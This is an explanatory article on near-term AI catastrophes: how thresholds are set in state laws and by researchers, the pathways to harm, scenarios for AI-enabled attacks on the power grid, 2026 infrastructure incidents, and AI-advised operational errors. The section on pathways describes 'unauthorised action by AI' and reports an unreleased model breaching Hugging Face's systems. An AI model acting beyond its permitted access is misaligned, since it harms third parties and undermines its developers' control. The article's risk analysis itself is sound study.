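# Near-term AI catastrophes short of superintelligence: how they could happen and how their likelihood and severity are judged

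## What counts as a catastrophe short of superintelligence?

A near-term AI catastrophe is harm amounting to at least dozens of deaths or around a billion dollars of damage, with a real contribution from an AI system that exists now or could exist within a few years. Examples could include a blackout lasting weeks, the release of a biological weapon, a market crash, or a war that starts from a misjudged warning. The AI system need not be the main cause. A hacker might use it as a tool, an engineer might trust its output too much, or a system with access to other computers might do something nobody asked for.

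Near-term AI catastrophes can involve programs that are still worse than people at many things. They do not require *superintelligence*, a system that outperforms humanity at nearly every intellectual task. Much of the public argument about AI concerns superintelligence and the chance that it takes control away from people or drives them extinct.

The category excludes everyday harm. Scams that use a cloned voice to take a pensioner's savings are common and do real damage, but they don't call for a national emergency response. At the upper end, usage varies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order as examples of catastrophic risk, and treats existential risk, which threatens humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of it. The survey behind the Forecasting Research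 Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) included a question about a global catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Both describe far more harm than American state legislators meant when they wrote "catastrophic" into law.

### Three questions and a small example

Safety engineers often split a risk into three questions, which Kaplan and Garrick set out in 1981: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies these questions to AI. An answer to the first question is a scenario that runs from a *hazard*, the source of the danger, to a *harm*, the damage people suffer. Officials need a probability to rank that scenario against floods or epidemics, and anyone trying to prevent the harm needs the scenario to find a step at which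 to intervene.

In an invented example, a gang sends fake invoices to small firms, writing 200 messages a month by hand. Each message has a 1% chance of getting a firm to pay a bill it does not owe, and the damage each time is $5,000. The gang takes $10,000 a month, which is the *baseline risk*, the risk that would exist if nobody used AI. Then the gang uses a language model to write the messages and sends 2,000 a month with the same success rate, so it takes $100,000 a month. The extra $90,000 is the *uplift*, the increase over the baseline that AI causes.

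Together, the gang, its steps, the small firms it targets and the resulting wrong payment make up a *threat model*. Touzet and colleagues use the term only for harms with an adversary behind them, but in wider usage it can also describe an accident, where a faulty system takes the place of the gang. If the gang hands the whole job to an *AI agent*, a system that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps with limited human input, the agent can also look up the firms and answer the bookkeeper's suspicious questions.

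Suppose the banks then start checking payees' names, and the success rate drops to one in a thousand. The language model writes as well as before and the gang sends as many messages, but the takings fall back to $10,000 and the uplift is gone. Touzet and colleagues argue more generally that a model's capabilities are a source of risk, not the risk itself, and that a capability test score should be one input to a risk model.

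Someone also has to choose the baseline, which is less fixed than the example suggests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations, includes a tier for models that give novices meaningful help towards known biological or chemical threats. It measures that help against the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots were in wide use. With that baseline, OpenAI cannot argue that its model adds nothing because a rival's would help just as much.

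### Where legislators, companies and researchers draw the line

There is no agreed threshold at which an accident becomes a catastrophe. California set one in SB 53, which covers *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. New York and Illinois then copied this definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote that state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

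The figure of 50 could easily have been different. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives the threshold as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Legislators later halved it, and in the act's opening findings they did not explain how they chose either the number of deaths or the dollar amount.

OpenAI uses two thresholds. For legal compliance, it uses 50 deaths or $1 billion, though the statutes also count serious injuries, which the company's paraphrase omits. To decide which capabilities need safeguards, it uses its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI describes this as a deliberately high bar. This threshold may change, since the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's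 *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Researchers also need thresholds, because they have to define an event before asking anyone how probable it is. In a survey run with the University of Queensland, the research group MIT FutureTech gave experts a rubric with five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and ten kinds of harm. Harm counts as catastrophic if it causes more than 1 million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses, but the global collapse of democracy or privacy also qualifies, even if no one dies. Besides its question about 10% of humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a smaller event, in which an AI-driven cause leads to at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages before the end of 2050.

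| Threshold | Wording from | People | Money | A $5 billion outage with no deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | AGORA | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Above the money line |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | New York State Senate | Same | Same | Above the money line |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Illinois General Assembly | Same | Same | Above the money line |
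| OpenAI, legal compliance | OpenAI | More than 50 dead | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Above the money line |
| OpenAI, "severe harm" | OpenAI | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Below |
| MIT and Queensland, "catastrophic" | MIT FutureTech | More than 1 million dead | $100 billion or more | Below, at the "severe" level |
| Forecasting Research Institute, major harm event | Forecasting Research Institute | At least 50 dead | $100 billion | Below |

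The last column follows one imaginary power cut through all the definitions. It clears the states' money line five times over and misses the three highest ones by a factor of at least 20. In the MIT and Queensland rubric it falls into the second-highest level, which runs from $100 million to $10 billion. (The rubric has an odd hole just above that. The catastrophic level begins at $100 billion, so a loss of $40 billion belongs nowhere.)

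Under the state acts, damage above the dollar threshold counts only if the AI also did one of three things. It must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The $5 billion outage would qualify if an AI agent broke into the grid operator's network unsupervised. If human hackers directed the model at every step, the outage seems not to qualify on a plain reading, since the clause on cyberattacks covers only unsupervised conduct. A bad error in the operator's own forecasting software would not qualify either, and such software is unlikely to be a frontier model. Lawyers could also argue about whether lost sales during a blackout are a loss of "property", which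 the acts define only as tangible or intangible property.

The definitions differ in the ratio of their financial threshold to their death threshold, as well as in how high they set each one. The ratio is $20 million per death in the state acts, $2 billion in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition and $100,000 in the MIT and Queensland rubric. Nobody meant these ratios as prices for a life, but they determine which threshold an event is more likely to meet. One air crash can kill 50 people, whereas single events that cost $100 billion are very rare, so a forecaster who answers the Institute's question is mostly forecasting deaths.

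Forecasts depend heavily on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the community forecast for *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* was 75% in January 2025, with a threshold of at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A matching question with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion stood at 25% a month earlier. These figures are old, and only 36 people had answered the second question, compared with 135 for the first, so the gap is a rough guide at best. Still, a newspaper could report either figure as the chance of an AI disaster.

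All three state acts count harm from a single incident, which leaves out losses that build up over time. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. That is about 21 times the states' monetary threshold, and five such years would pass $100 billion. But the total combines many separate thefts, and criminals would have committed a large share of them without AI. The MIT and Queensland question asked how likely each level of harm was over the five years from 2025 to 2030. Its published wording doesn't require the harm to come from one event, although Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) presented the top level as "an event". Gradual and sudden losses call for different responses, because banks and police can adapt to fraud that grows by a few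 billion dollars a year, while a sudden loss of the same size can overwhelm hospitals or insurers before they have time to adapt.

### What developers must assess

The state laws mostly impose duties that apply before anything goes wrong. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it judges whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Normally every three months, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Developers must report a *critical safety incident*, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15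 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's amended act in March 2026. It closely tracks California's, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the ordinary reporting deadline to 72 hours, the same as in Illinois. Illinois's framework duty starts in 2028, along with a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no such audit requirement in the other two states.

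In all three states, developers set their own capability thresholds, and the required assessments need not include a numerical probability. A company can therefore comply by describing carefully what could happen while remaining vague about how likely it is.

Chin lists the four systemic risks named in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a companion to its AI Act: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for instance through election interference. The code also calls on signatories to model each risk by working out the pathways through which it could lead to harm.

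Some of the events that worry people most do not fit well into these lists. Neither the code's four risks nor the conduct named in the state acts includes financial crises or infrastructure accidents as such. The state acts also exclude lawful federal activity, so their definition leaves out most American military use of AI.

### Four kinds of pathway

Chin reviews many of the schemes researchers have used to sort AI catastrophes and finds the categories fairly subjective. One of these schemes distinguishes misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A similar scheme suits near-term events because it groups them by where the harm starts.

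In *deliberate misuse*, AI makes it easier for a person to cause harm that they want, or that they accept in order to make money. Examples include attacks on power grids, industrial-scale fraud and mass-casualty weapons. The natural measure is uplift, or how much AI adds to what people could already do, since sabotage and fraud existed long before AI.

In an *accident*, nobody wants the harm, and the system fails at something people wanted it to do. For example, a utility's software might forecast a coming storm incorrectly, and the operators might follow its recommendations.

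In *unauthorised action by AI*, a system succeeds at something people did not want. An agent pursues its task by means that its user or developer never permitted. This has already happened on a small scale. The Free Press Journal reported that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A *failure of connected systems* arises from how the parts interact. In a *cascading failure*, the loss of one part overloads or disables the next, as when a power line trips and its current shifts to neighbouring lines. In a *correlated failure*, many systems fail together because they share a component, supplier, model or flaw. If a hundred banks rely on the same AI model for trading, for example, they may all sell at once. Chin draws here on Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which complex, tightly coupled systems can fail disastrously even when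 each component seems to work as intended.

Real events will mix these categories. A military crisis could begin with an accident, such as a misread radar signal, and grow because each side's systems react to the other's. The categories are still useful because they need different remedies. Checks on who buys access to a model hinder criminals but don't prevent a bad storm forecast. A laboratory test of one model can reveal dangerous chemistry knowledge, but it predicts poorly how a hundred copies will behave in a falling market.

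## Could attackers using AI black out a large region?

Officials who worry about deliberate attacks often name a long blackout first, because hospitals, water pumps, phone networks and shops all depend on electricity. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recounts how a Russian military unit hacked into Ukraine's grid in 2015 and, with computers alone, left over 200,000 people without power for several hours. A catastrophic blackout would have to be thousands of times larger. Whether AI could make that possible depends on how a grid fails, and even more on how engineers restore power.

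### How a grid fails and recovers

A power grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers use from one second to the next. Operators can monitor this balance through the grid's frequency, the rate at which the current alternates (60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe). If a large power station stops, the remaining generators slow down slightly under the extra load and the frequency falls. Reserve plants and batteries then raise their output. If that isn't enough, automatic switches cut power to some neighbourhoods to keep the rest supplied, and protective equipment disconnects generators before running at the wrong speed damages them.

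Transmission lines have limits too. Suppose three identical lines carry 900 megawatts into a city, 300 each, and each can carry at most 400. If a tree brings down one line, the other two have to carry 450 each, so their protective switches disconnect them and the city loses power, although only one line broke. This is a small cascading failure. Operators guard against it by running the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single component. Here they would send no more than 800 megawatts through the three lines, so that if one failed, the other two would carry 400 each. Two lines would then have to fail together to black out the city.

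*Cyber Attacks on Power Grids*, by Subramaniam Rajkumar, Ştefanov and colleagues, attributes cascading failures to several statistically rare events occurring together. If two lines fail independently, each on one day in a thousand, both will fail on the same day about once in a million days. An attacker who controls the switches on both lines can disconnect them together on any day they choose.

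A cascading failure can spread across a country in minutes, but it leaves most of the equipment intact because protective switches disconnect lines and generators before they burn out. Engineers then restart the grid piece by piece, beginning with plants that need no outside power to start. Spain and Portugal lost power shortly after midday on 28 April 2025, in a blackout that no attacker caused. Portugal's system was fully back by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by 04:00, according to Industrial News' *After Iberia's blackout, the race to build fault-resilient infrastructure is on*. An attacker who wants a blackout to last a week has to break machines that take longer than that to replace, or keep interfering while engineers restore power.

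Utilities run their equipment with *operational technology*, the computers and controllers that switch circuits, open valves and regulate generators. The basic device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and operates machinery according to a stored program. Many PLCs are old and badly protected, so getting into one may be easier than getting into a well-run office network, but using it to do lasting damage is hard.

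Cyberattacks can be harder to repeat across power grid sites than across offices. Office computers are much alike, so criminals who lock up one company's files can do the same to the next, and neither company can recover files it hasn't backed up. A substation controller, by contrast, only directs the equipment around it, so if an intruder opens a circuit breaker, a technician can drive out and close it by hand. To wreck a transformer or a turbine, the intruder has to understand that particular site and get past protective devices, some of which are mechanical or run separately from the main controls. The next site may have different machines, wiring and settings, so the intruder would have to study much of it from scratch.

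Johansmeyer (2025) compared several blackouts to see whether a cyberattack on the grid might cause civil unrest. He found no significant unrest in these cases and notes that damage from cyberattacks is often reversible. But some attacks destroy equipment. Hackers undermined Iran's nuclear programme by making centrifuges destroy themselves, an operation that *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) lists with the Ukrainian blackout as the work of states without AI. On a grid, the corresponding worry is the largest transformers, because manufacturers build them to order and a replacement can take a year or more.

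### The $100 billion attack

In July 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published Matthew van der Merwe's report *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* The report considers an extreme case in which AI enables a cyberattack on the US grid that causes $100 billion in economic damage. Van der Merwe estimates that this much damage would require a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week.

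If 100 million people lose power for seven days, a $100 billion loss works out to about $143 per person per day. The US economy produces roughly $240 per resident per day, so the estimate equals about 60% of normal output in the blacked-out area. That seems reasonable, because some firms have generators and some factories catch up later, while spoiled food and broken machinery add costs beyond lost output.

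The Ukrainian blackout amounted to about 50,000 person-days without power, if 200,000 people were cut off for six hours. The American scenario is 14,000 times larger, which is consistent with GovAI's statement that it would be four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record.

| Blackout | People and duration | Person-days | Damage at $143 per person-day |
|---|---|---|---|
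| Ukraine, 2015 | 200,000 for about six hours | 50,000 | $7 million |
| One that just meets the American state laws' money line | 1 million for a week | 7 million | $1 billion |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 (upper bound) | 56 million for 12 to 15 hours | 35 million | $5 billion |
| GovAI's smaller scenario | For example, 10 million for a week | 70 million | $10 billion |
| GovAI's main scenario | 100 million for a week | 700 million | $100 billion |

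The Iberian figure is too high because it assumes that everyone on the mainland of both countries had no power until engineers had finished restoring it. Even so, it is only a twentieth of the figure for the main scenario, because the blackout was over by the next morning. Using a constant $143 is also crude, since an hour without power is mostly a nuisance, whereas by the fifth day hospitals and phone masts may have run out of diesel. That American figure is also too high for Ukraine, where incomes are far lower. These corrections could change a row severalfold, which is small compared with a 14,000-fold gap.

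Van der Merwe analyses two pathways to a blackout of this size. In the first, attackers physically damage critical equipment. They may need to strike only once, since the power stays off until utilities repair or replace the equipment. But each machine is a separate engineering problem, and attackers must break enough of them that utilities cannot route power around the damage or replace the machines from stocks of spares.

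The other pathway is to trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. A limited number of well-chosen failures can spread across the grid and cause the initial blackout. Sustaining it is harder, because the attackers must prevent a recovery that would otherwise take a day or so, even as engineers disconnect suspicious computers, operate equipment by hand and search for whoever is responsible.

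GovAI finds no single narrow technical bottleneck on these pathways. Limited operational capacity appears to hold attackers back, because they would need to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

Attacking more sites takes more work and raises the chance of being caught. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a skilled team needs three months to get into one site, learn its equipment and prepare. A hundred sites then take 25 team-years, and the earliest intrusions have to stay hidden until the last is ready. If defenders have a 3% chance of noticing each intrusion, the chance that they notice at least one is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%, and a utility that finds an intruder can warn the others. An AI system that makes the teams five times as fast cuts the work to five team-years, which a modest organisation could manage. The chance of detection stays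 at about 95% unless the AI also makes the intrusions harder to spot or shortens the time they have to stay hidden.

In an analysis that predates today's language models, the Council on Foreign Relations thought it unlikely that security measures would stop a determined and capable adversary, and said that efforts to share warnings across the industry were at an early stage. It also cited a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's in which attackers cause a widespread blackout even though they take down only 10% of the generators they target.

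If the constraint is coordination, a test of hacking skill can measure only part of the danger. Breaking into every machine on a practice network shows that a model can do some of the work at each site, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can run a hundred operations at once without one of them exposing the others. However, AI agents might also take over the work of coordination. A developer can run many copies of one agent, and each copy could study a different substation without anyone having to recruit, train or pay another expert. The limit that van der Merwe identifies could therefore loosen faster than a limit set by scarce equipment or materials.

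The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2025) argues that spreading generation across many small sources and batteries could force an attacker to disrupt far more targets, and that advanced batteries may one day help restart a dead grid. It also warns that decentralisation won't solve every problem. Energy aggregators and startups now control the flow of power from many of these small sources, increasingly with the help of AI. If one company controls ten thousand home batteries, an attacker might be able to disrupt them all by compromising that company.

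### Which attackers AI helps most

RAND, an American research organisation, ranks attackers by operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the research group SaferAI used this scale and assigned grid sabotage to attackers at OC4, the level of leading cyber-capable institutions. It placed a crime syndicate of about ten people with around $1 million in resources at roughly OC3.

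Criminals seeking a ransom have little reason to want a large blackout. A ten-person syndicate seeks a ransom of about $1 million on average. Blacking out half the country would earn it no more than that, and police and intelligence services across the West would search for its members. Criminals may still cause a large outage by misjudging how far their attack will spread.

Terrorists might want to cause a large blackout. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how advanced systems could help small non-state groups attack critical infrastructure, and suggests that such groups may be more willing than states to do so because they face less accountability and fear retaliation less. But these groups start with almost no capacity to attack a grid, so AI would have to supply nearly all of it. GovAI argues that any AI system able to help low-skilled attackers cause a $100 billion blackout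 would probably pose more serious risks in other domains. Help with biological weapons is an obvious candidate.

The most capable states may already be able to black out a large region, so a lack of ability isn't what stops them. GovAI judges that, outside active conflict, the prospect of retaliation or escalation makes these states significantly less willing to attack, so making attacks easier would have an unclear effect on the risk. SaferAI built this restraint into one of its models, in which a state prepares to cause billions of dollars in losses on the US grid but stops short of damage that would bring certain retaliation. States are less restrained once fighting starts. Fortune's *America hacked Venezuela's grid to literally turn off the lights* (2026) reported that the US carried out a cyberattack on Venezuela's grid on 3 January.

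Deterrence also depends on the victim knowing whom to blame. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that stealthier cyberattacks would weaken the threat of retaliation and so make attacks more likely. AI could make attacks harder to trace, for instance by helping one country's hackers imitate another's. It is less clear how much this would matter for the largest attacks, because very few governments could black out 100 million Americans, and one already in a crisis with the United States could hardly count on remaining anonymous.

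This reasoning suggests that help from AI would matter most to moderately capable attackers, such as governments and state-backed groups that have a motive and some skill but cannot yet run many operations together. An AI system could do the work of the additional teams they would need, and a smaller attack may be enough for their purposes.

### Why a smaller scenario may be a better trigger

Van der Merwe's concern is with how AI developers set *capability thresholds*, the levels of tested ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold a system back. Safeguards cost money and can lock out legitimate users, so the scenario behind a threshold should identify when they begin to reduce risk. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed for that scenario alone. By the time AI could make a weak group capable of the attack, other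 dangers should already have prompted action. If AI only helps a leading state, nobody can say with confidence that the risk has gone up.

Van der Merwe judges that attacks causing $10 billion in damage appear "qualitatively easier" and may provide more useful thresholds. If an outage costs $143 per person per day, such an attack could leave 10 million people without power for a week or 35 million for two days. That plausibly requires hitting fewer targets and obstructing repair engineers for less time, so attackers in the middle of the scale could manage it sooner.

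The smaller scenario is also hard to assess. It is still 1,400 times as large as the Ukrainian blackout, so nobody can check from experience how much easier it would be to cause. Its losses would also fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that plans only for losses on that scale would be planning for attacks even larger than the one GovAI considers a poor trigger.

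### What attackers did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, cyberattacks hit industrial controllers at American water facilities. Minnesota, the first state to report them, had at least 30 water-related incidents on 26 and 27 July, according to The Straits Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*. The attacks eventually affected facilities in 12 states. Some places had flooding or a drop in water pressure, and some authorities told residents to boil their water, according to Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days*, which cites The Telegraph. Unnamed American officials blamed Tehran, but the government did not formally do so, and President Trump said he did not believe Iran was involved.

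In the same month, suspected Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) quotes Michael Shanks, the energy minister, confirming that an incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator". The plant was so small that its owner had no legal duty to report cyber activity, and its loss had no noticeable effect on the national supply. The attack fully succeeded against its target but caused zero person-days of blackout by the measure used above. The length of the outage is more worrying than the size of the plant, because staff spent the four days getting it running again and van der Merwe's scenario needs outages only about twice as long, though at a great many sites at once.

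These accounts do not attribute either set of attacks to AI. The official evidence of AI in attacks on controllers came on 19 August in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint warning from the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA. It reported that hackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into a widely used family of Siemens controllers, and were disguising the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Their main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The agencies assessed that the hackers were probably exploring these facilities and refining their tools so that they could disrupt the facilities later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, without confirmed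 destructive attacks.

The agencies write that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such tools. They do not quantify the reduction or name the attackers, so it is hard to tell whether AI has enabled beginners to build these tools or has mainly made skilled hackers faster. The scripts drew on public information and exploited known weaknesses in controllers that their owners had left exposed to the internet or poorly protected, so a patient specialist could have written them by hand. Still, saving time at each site would help an attacker who had a hundred sites to prepare. The agencies mostly recommend long-standing remedies, such as taking controllers off the internet, installing updates and tightening access.

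On the night of 11 October, attackers made refrigerators and freezers heat up in supermarkets across France. The attack affected about 700 shops, including some 300 belonging to the group that owns Intermarché, according to The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail*. Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026) reported that prosecutors in Paris had opened an investigation into the food losses and fires. When these reports appeared, nobody had claimed responsibility or confirmed that the attackers used AI.

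Early figures for the damage varied widely. One manager in Normandy threw out €3,000 of food. Two shops in the Alsatian town of Haguenau lost €270,000 between them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. If all 700 shops lost as much as the one in Normandy, the total would be about €2 million. At the Haguenau average, it would be about €95 million, roughly a tenth of the monetary threshold in the American state laws.

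The number of sites is the more important figure, because the attackers reached hundreds of targets, as GovAI's scenario requires, without needing to study hundreds of different machines. Many of the shops used the same makes of controller, which let the attackers deliberately cause a correlated failure. The manufacturer, the Danish company Danfoss, said that most of the affected devices were old products that no longer received software or security updates. According to Infosecurity Magazine, researchers had presented weaknesses in one Danfoss controller at a hacking conference in August, and a scan later that month found 3,726 of that model reachable from the public internet. Large power stations and substations differ from one another far more than shop freezers do, but home batteries and solar equipment, which manufacturers sell by the thousand, may be more like the freezers.

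### How close is a large attack?

Experienced practitioners read this record differently. In March 2026 Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, said that the threat was escalating and that the grid's expansion for AI was giving adversaries more to attack (McDonnell, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*, 2026). McDonnell added that the United States had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. Seven former officials and security experts described the major attacks they feared for Axios' *The Big One* (2026), and several said utilities were vulnerable. *The Big One* argues that AI could turn manageable intrusions into large crises just by scaling up and speeding up existing tools.

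*How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, opens with a more extreme scenario. In 2030, electricity, banking, aviation and phones all fail together, and the government doesn't know who is responsible. CSIS uses the scenario to examine gaps in the American response. It is useful for planning, but it isn't evidence that anyone could carry out such an attack. Attackers targeting several sectors at once would face the coordination problem GovAI describes in each one.

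Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, predicted in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that familiar tactics would quietly evolve, amplified by autonomous systems, rather than give way to a dramatic new class of attack. Another interviewee thought the target would probably be a less protected sector, such as water or food. Attackers hit those two sectors in July and October, although AI has no confirmed part in either case.

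Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, thinks the threat is less bad than people imagine but worse than most realise. The evidence supports both judgments. The largest known cyberattacks on grids were about ten thousand times too small to cause the imagined catastrophe, and the attackers most able to mount a large enough attack have strong reasons not to. Yet within a few months, intruders kept a power station shut for four days, disturbed water supplies in a dozen states and spoiled food in hundreds of shops. Few people outside the industry would have guessed that attackers could reach so much equipment.

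AI may also help defenders. S&P Global (2026) reports that on 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to find and fix weaknesses before adversaries exploit them. This should work best for software whose makers still issue updates and whose owners install them. Much operational technology doesn't meet both conditions. A model can find a flaw in a fifteen-year-old controller as easily for an attacker as for its owner, but if the manufacturer no longer supports the device, the owner has to isolate or replace it.

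## Could AI cause infrastructure to fail without an attacker?

Infrastructure also fails without an attacker, through mistakes, worn-out parts and software bugs. AI could add to these failures by making an error while running or advising on equipment, or by writing or installing a software change that breaks a service. It could also find security flaws faster than operators can safely fix them. Where many operators depend on the same model, cloud service or supplier, one fault could stop all of them.

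### Four outages in November 2026

The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued* reported seven major outages between 12 and 17 November 2026. They included failures at Microsoft's email and office services, American air traffic control, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), a US foreign intelligence agency. Officials said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages.

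Microsoft's outage began on 12 November and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. People in more than 70 countries reported problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026), and British hospitals cancelled some operations. The Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion.

The fault lay in Microsoft's gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to services such as email. In July the company had begun installing a fix with a hidden defect on these servers. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that load tests missed the defect partly because Microsoft tended to run them on weaker machines, which the defect affected less.

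On 12 November, nearly 14% of the gateway's servers were out of service for an unrelated reason, a routine switch had sent the chat service Teams through the same gateway as email, and American offices were at their busiest. Servers froze under the load, and Microsoft's systems redirected their requests to the remaining servers, which then froze too. More than 80% were unresponsive in less than two hours, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, and the barriers meant to keep such a failure within one part of the network failed. If a fifth of the servers had carried all the traffic, each would have handled five times its normal share.

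The next afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026) called it the longest such stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. A contractor had been replacing a router, a device that directs data between networks, at a radio site in Arkansas. About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds then made older equipment unstable, and radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that traffic resumed at 8:15 that evening, nearly five hours after the trouble began. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop.

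None of the three explanations given for the failure involves AI. The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that on 1 December the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that a technician had forced the installation through without realising that the fibre-optic line he was connecting had a fault. His account rests on a preliminary analysis. A day later Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the equipment was not defective and the contractor had configured it badly, but he added that L3Harris had yet to hand over its logs, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*.

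Senator Maria Cantwell asked Duffy why this installation had gone wrong after 68 others had caused no trouble. A run of 68 successes doesn't show that the failure rate is very low. If one installation in 50 went wrong, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of 68 successes in a row. The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. At that rate, about 70 of the conversions would fail.

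JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had trouble processing transactions on 16 November and blamed a software bug. Customers of several other banks also reported problems, and JPMorgan said other banks might see delays, but only in transactions with JPMorgan, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. Transactions were back to normal by the evening. On 17 November the NSA's classified network went down during what the agency called scheduled routine maintenance. The agency told most of its staff to stay away.

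### AI in the control room

None of these published explanations involves an AI system giving equipment a wrong instruction. Electricity grid operators, at least, rarely let AI control equipment. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* cites an International Energy Agency survey in which 23% of grid operators said they used AI in daily operations such as forecasting demand, while 70% used it for planning and equipment maintenance. Operators preferred software that advises them over software that makes critical decisions.

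Bad advice can still cause a blackout. Operators have traditionally assumed a fixed, cautious limit for each transmission line. Wind cools a line and lets it carry more, so some AI tools now estimate the limit from detailed weather data. The operator in the earlier three-line example sends the city no more than 800 megawatts. If an AI tool predicts a strong wind and raises each line's limit from 400 to 450 megawatts, the operator can send 900. Then the wind drops and a tree brings down one line. The other two have to carry 450 each, which is too much without the wind, and the city loses power even though the operator followed the rules.

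For this to happen, the forecast has to be wrong and a line has to fail before anyone notices. Sensors on the line or an operator who checks the actual wind speed could catch the error. CSIS warns that the inner workings of AI systems are hard to verify, and recommends human oversight of critical decisions, trials on simulated grids and backup systems. But human oversight may weaken over time, because an operator who has seen a tool give good advice for three years has little reason to keep checking it.

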